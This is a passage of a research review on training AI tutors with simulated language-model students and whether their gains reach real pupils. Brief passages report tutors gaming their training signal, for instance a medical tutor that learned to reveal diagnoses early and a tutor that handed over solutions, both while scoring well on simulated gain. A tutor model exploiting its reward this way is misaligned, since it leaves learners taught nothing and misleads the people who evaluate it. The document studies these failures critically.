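More recent results with language models are similar. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user trained on human conversations and on 13 realistic behaviour patterns. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when each of nine unfamiliar models played the user. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), one agent trained with the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS as its user, and another with the 120-billion-parameter version. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with its own training partner, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. Each agent had only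 one training run, but it seems that even two models from the same family can differ enough for an agent to specialise.

These results support varied training, but they measure success at tasks such as handling a customer's request, where the agent succeeds if the customer gets the right booking, regardless of how it was done. Tutoring is harder to measure this way because a student who gives the right answer may have learned nothing.

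*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) varies its simulated students more systematically than other tutoring work. Each training session draws a new student, who may be a complete novice or already know most of the material. The trained policy only chooses which topic to teach next, and a separate language model writes what the tutor says. This variation can stop a tutor from memorising one order of topics, but because the policy doesn't choose the wording, the work can't show whether variety would stop a tutor from learning favoured phrases.

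No published experiment appears to train the same conversational tutor with one language-model student and with several, and compare how much each version exploits its students. Macina and colleagues trained with one frozen student and used others only for testing. A trial would not be expensive, since the dialogues could be divided among the student models. The main complication is that each student model would need its own set of suitably hard problems.

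Better simulated students also can't fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a tutor that leads groups of students through medical cases. In early experiments, its reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon. A more realistic group would not have helped, because real medical students can also repeat a diagnosis they have just heard.

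## Do gains with simulated students carry over to people?

No published study appears to have trained a conversational tutor on a language-model student and then tested what pupils learned from it. The closest case is a Dutch trial of a tutoring system. With simulated students, the system beat fixed prompts, but with real students it did no better than a fixed prompt. Other trials show that AI tutors can help people learn, but none of them tested training on simulated students.

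### What 88 studies measured

Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies on an "evidence ladder" by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports. The last column below is a count from their study-by-study table.

| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies | Of these, with a simulated student |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component works, or single replies are sound | 12 | 5 |
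| E2 | The tutoring is of good quality | 49 | 5 |
| E3 | The tutoring affects a task or the learner's behaviour | 17 | 4 |
| E4 | Real learners improve | 9 | 0 |
| E5 | Learning transfers or lasts | 1 | 0 |

Ten studies measured human learning, and none of them used a simulated student. One of the ten tested transfer or delayed retention. Of the 15 studies that optimised a tutor by training, only one measured human learning, and it optimised the choice of exercises rather than the conversation. Level E3 doesn't require human participants, and the audit places TutorRL there although only a simulated student took its post-test.

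The ladder ranks claims, not the quality of the research. Many of the 88 studies produced a benchmark or a model of the learner and made no claim that anyone had learned.

Adak and colleagues conclude from the human studies that AI tutors can teach, but that this depends on how the help is structured and whether learners engage with it. The tutoring system Ruffle&Riley engaged learners more than reading did, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term. Long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to substantial tutoring conversations. Tests with simulated students would not reveal this problem, because simulated students always answer.

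### Five hazards

The audit also lists five ways in which a simulated student can flatter a tutor:

- Fake confusion: the student acts out a misunderstanding that doesn't come from a gap in its knowledge, or gets over it unrealistically fast.
- Competence or answer leakage: the student has information or skills that the learner it plays should lack.
- Profile leakage: the student's written profile dictates its replies. A student described as a football fan might do better whenever the tutor mentions a match, which would make the tutor look good at personalising.
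- Simulator–judge circularity: the same model, or a close relative, plays the student and judges the tutor.
- Mismatched learning dynamics: the student sounds plausible but makes mistakes, seeks help, persists or responds to teaching differently from real pupils.

The re-solving that Do and colleagues measured combines fake confusion with leaked competence. Adak and colleagues single out mismatched dynamics as the hazard for which comparisons with real learners provide direct evidence. They recommend comparing how long misconceptions last in simulated and real students, and how each group recovers from them.

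### What teachers noticed

Some of the evidence for that mismatch comes from interviews with teachers. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated sixth-graders for the MathDial dataset, averaging 35 conversations each. The students were simulated by GPT-3.5-turbo, which was instructed to believe a wrong solution.

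Ten of the teachers found the simulated pupils fairly attentive, and eight noticed no particularly emotional responses. Their real pupils get frustrated, frightened or embarrassed when they are confused, and some go quiet or give up, whereas the simulated ones always tried again. The teachers also found the simulated pupils' language too complex and technical for children. Some simulated pupils dropped their whole approach as soon as the teacher objected. Two-thirds of the teachers said the simulated pupils sometimes lost track of the conversation, but just as many said real pupils do this too. All but one thought the lack of emotion might just be due to communicating by text.

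A tutor trained with a simulated pupil that never gives up is not penalized for being tedious, but tedium matters a lot with real pupils. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM and edited its messages. Their most common edit, at 44.3% of the total, adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils.

Teachers' ratings of realism may not catch a simulated student that is too easy to teach. While creating the MathDial dataset, teachers rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. The simulated pupil's confusion was resolved in 83% of those conversations and 43% of the rest. Teachers evidently found it normal for a pupil to eventually reach the right answer, so they could have rated a pupil that corrected itself after any objection as realistic. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and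 newer ones may have different faults.

### From simulated students to Dutch pupils

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a router partly on simulated students and then tried it with pupils. The router is a small network that uses the subject and topic to pick one of 20 teaching prompts for the conversation. A language model then tutors using that prompt.

Another language model played motivated, mediocre and unmotivated students. GPT-5-mini rated each finished conversation on 14 yes-or-no features, such as whether the tutor adjusted its help and whether the student's answers were mostly correct. The weighted rating was the router's reward.

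With simulated students, the router scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 and 0.64 for two fixed prompts. The tutor's behaviour scored about the same in all three. The router's lead came mostly from higher scores for the students' side of the conversation, including more correct answers. A simulator could most easily inflate that part of the score.

The lead disappeared in a live trial with 359 Dutch high-school students and 656 conversations. The router scored 0.565, about 0.02 standard deviations below the company's existing prompt at 0.569, a difference well within chance. The simulation had favoured a prompt called "Feynman", which asks the student to explain the topic to the tutor. Real conversations scored 0.558 with that prompt and 0.622 with "Coach", which gives supportive, step-by-step help. A plausible reason is that a language model can always produce the explanation Feynman asks for,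 which a confused teenager often can't do.

The router switched from Feynman to Coach because it kept training on real conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the switch as a successful transfer from simulation to reality, but it is better evidence for learning from pupils than for learning from simulators.

The trial is also an imperfect test of the simulator. The live router had only 2,000 steps of simulated training, while the router in the simulated benchmark had 16,000, and the result for Coach comes from 45 conversations. Students also took no unaided test at the end. They went on to a practice exercise the same day after 20.8% of the router's conversations and 19.6% of the others, with no clear difference between the two rates. Their accuracy on those exercises did not differ significantly either.

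### Trials that measured learning

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the only study in the audit that both trained a tutor and measured human learning. In the study, 1,047 students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course with an AI chatbot. Half solved practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Both groups used the same chatbot.

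Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices. The standard error was 0.067, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

No language model played a student. The algorithm planned ahead with a small formula for the number of serious attempts a learner needs to solve a standard problem:

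next attempts = floor + (current attempts − floor) × exp(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

The floor is the number of attempts the learner would still need after full practice. Difficulty runs from 0 to 3. For a learner who now needs 5 attempts, with a floor of 2 and a speed of 0.3, the formula predicts 4.1 attempts after an easy problem and 2.9 after a very hard one.

This learner would be easy to exploit because harder problems always teach it more. An algorithm rewarded for mastery would assign only very hard problems. Chung and colleagues instead rewarded the algorithm for matching difficulty to skill, partly to keep students engaged. It moved from easy to medium problems once a learner had covered 40% of the distance to the floor, and to very hard ones at 80%. It also used the real student's attempts to revise its estimate of that student after every problem, a correction that a tutor trained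 on a frozen student doesn't get.

The result therefore supports using a simple, regularly corrected learner model to choose exercises. It provides little evidence about whether a language-model student can train a tutor to talk. The gain also seems to have come through students' effort. Both groups finished about the same number of problems, and a statistical analysis linked almost all of the benefit to time spent and attempts made. That analysis can't rule out other causes, but if it is right, the tutor worked through students' effort. A simulated student doesn't get bored, so it has no comparable effort for a tutor to influence.

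AI tutors that weren't trained on students can also help people. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models with two simple prompts as tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The study assigned 2,383 people to one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutoring. After an hour, AI tutoring had raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than no tutoring, or about 0.38 standard deviations. It came within 0.58 points of human tutoring. Participants took the test straight after the session, so the result doesn't show how much they retained.

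In the UK trial, pupils who had worked with the supervised LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor and 56.2% for those who received only a written hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it could be due to chance. The trial compared a finished, supervised tutor with other kinds of help, so it can't show how any part of the model's training contributed.

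### The dispute over outside ratings

Nobody has tested whether people learn from these tutors, so the case for simulated students rests on other measures. Defenders can argue that a simulator doesn't have to be realistic if it produces a better tutor. EDUARDO improved on benchmarks outside its training environment, and chess players preferred the tutor that Yang and colleagues trained with StudentSim. If a tutor had only learned to exploit its simulator, independent judges would probably notice at least some of the damage. Developers also can't run a school trial for every version of a model, so they need a cheaper way to choose.

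The opposing view is that such ratings reward tutoring that looks good. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had human tutors compare AI and human tutoring on school mathematics problems without knowing which was which. Raters with teaching experience rated the AI higher on engagement, empathy, scaffolding (support that helps learners do the work themselves) and conciseness. The study did not measure whether the AI's pupils learned more.

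Chung and colleagues also randomised the chatbot's teaching style and found no significant difference between styles in exam performance or engagement, which favours the sceptics. But all the styles withheld direct answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether handing over answers matters.

There is little direct evidence on whether ratings predict learning. In the Dutch trial, students were more accurate on exercises after conversations that the AI judge had rated above average (76%, compared with 70%), but with only 56 cases this could easily be chance. In StudentBench, experts preferred Anthropic's models for lesson plans and practice problems, while a different tutor had the highest average gain in each of the seven parts of the exam. Ratings may not predict learning, or the gains may just have been too noisy to rank the tutors. With about 150 sessions per tutor, a difference between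 two tutors had to be at least 5 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the whole benefit of AI tutoring was only slightly larger than that.

The sceptics have the better argument about what ratings can prove, but ratings are still useful for rejecting tutors. A teacher who sees a tutor give false explanations, or solve every problem for the pupil, has a good reason not to use it. A high rating is much weaker evidence in a tutor's favour, particularly when the raters look for the same behaviour that training rewarded.

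### A trial that could settle it

The most informative trial would compare tutors that have the same simulated gain but behave differently. Macina and colleagues have already trained a suitable pair, their 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full recipe and the version without the judges' gates. The version without the gates handed over the solution about twice as often, with much the same simulated gain, and did worse on an outside benchmark. Pupils should learn about equally from both tutors if simulated gain carries over to people, but more from the full-recipe tutor if the benchmark is the better predictor.

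The trial would randomly assign pupils to one of the two tutors or to practice without a tutor. Without the practice group, a tie between the tutors could mean that neither had taught anything. All pupils would spend the same time on the same problems. They would then take an unaided test on new problems, and another several weeks later. Neither the tutors nor their developers should see the test questions in advance. Teachers could rate a sample of the conversations without knowing which tutor was used or how the pupils scored.

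| Result with pupils | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Equal on both tests, and better than practice alone | Simulated gain was right about this pair, and the extra handovers did no measurable harm |
| Equal at first, with the guiding tutor ahead weeks later | Simulated gain misses how well learning lasts |
| Guiding tutor ahead on both tests | Simulated gain misses a difference that the ratings caught |
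| Tutor with more handovers ahead on both tests | The ratings favoured the wrong tutor, and simulated gain missed the difference |

Detecting a difference of d standard deviations, again with 80% power, requires about 15.7 / d² pupils per group. For a difference of 0.15, as in Taipei, that is about 700. Chung and colleagues' final analysis covered 74% of their participants, and at that rate a trial would have to enrol about 950 pupils per group, or 2,850 across three groups. This is somewhat more than in StudentBench, which took two months, but a delayed test would take longer and probably lose more participants. Adjusting for pre-test scores would reduce the number needed.

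A tie would also need an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two tutors doesn't show that they are equal. With 700 pupils per group, the 90% interval around the difference would extend about 0.09 standard deviations on each side, which is narrow enough to rule out a large advantage for either tutor.

Supervision complicates the design. Small models make factual errors, so schools may want someone to check the messages, as in the UK trial. But if supervisors rewrote every handover, they would remove the difference the trial was meant to test. They could instead block only false or unsafe messages and record how often they did so for each tutor.

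Testing one pair of tutors would not validate simulated gain in general. Training each version several times and spreading the pupils across the copies would reduce the risk that a difference comes from one unusual training run. To test whether simulated gain ranks tutors correctly, researchers would also need pairs of tutors with similar ratings but different simulated gains. If pupils learned more from the tutors with higher simulated gains, the simulator would be measuring something that the ratings do not measure.
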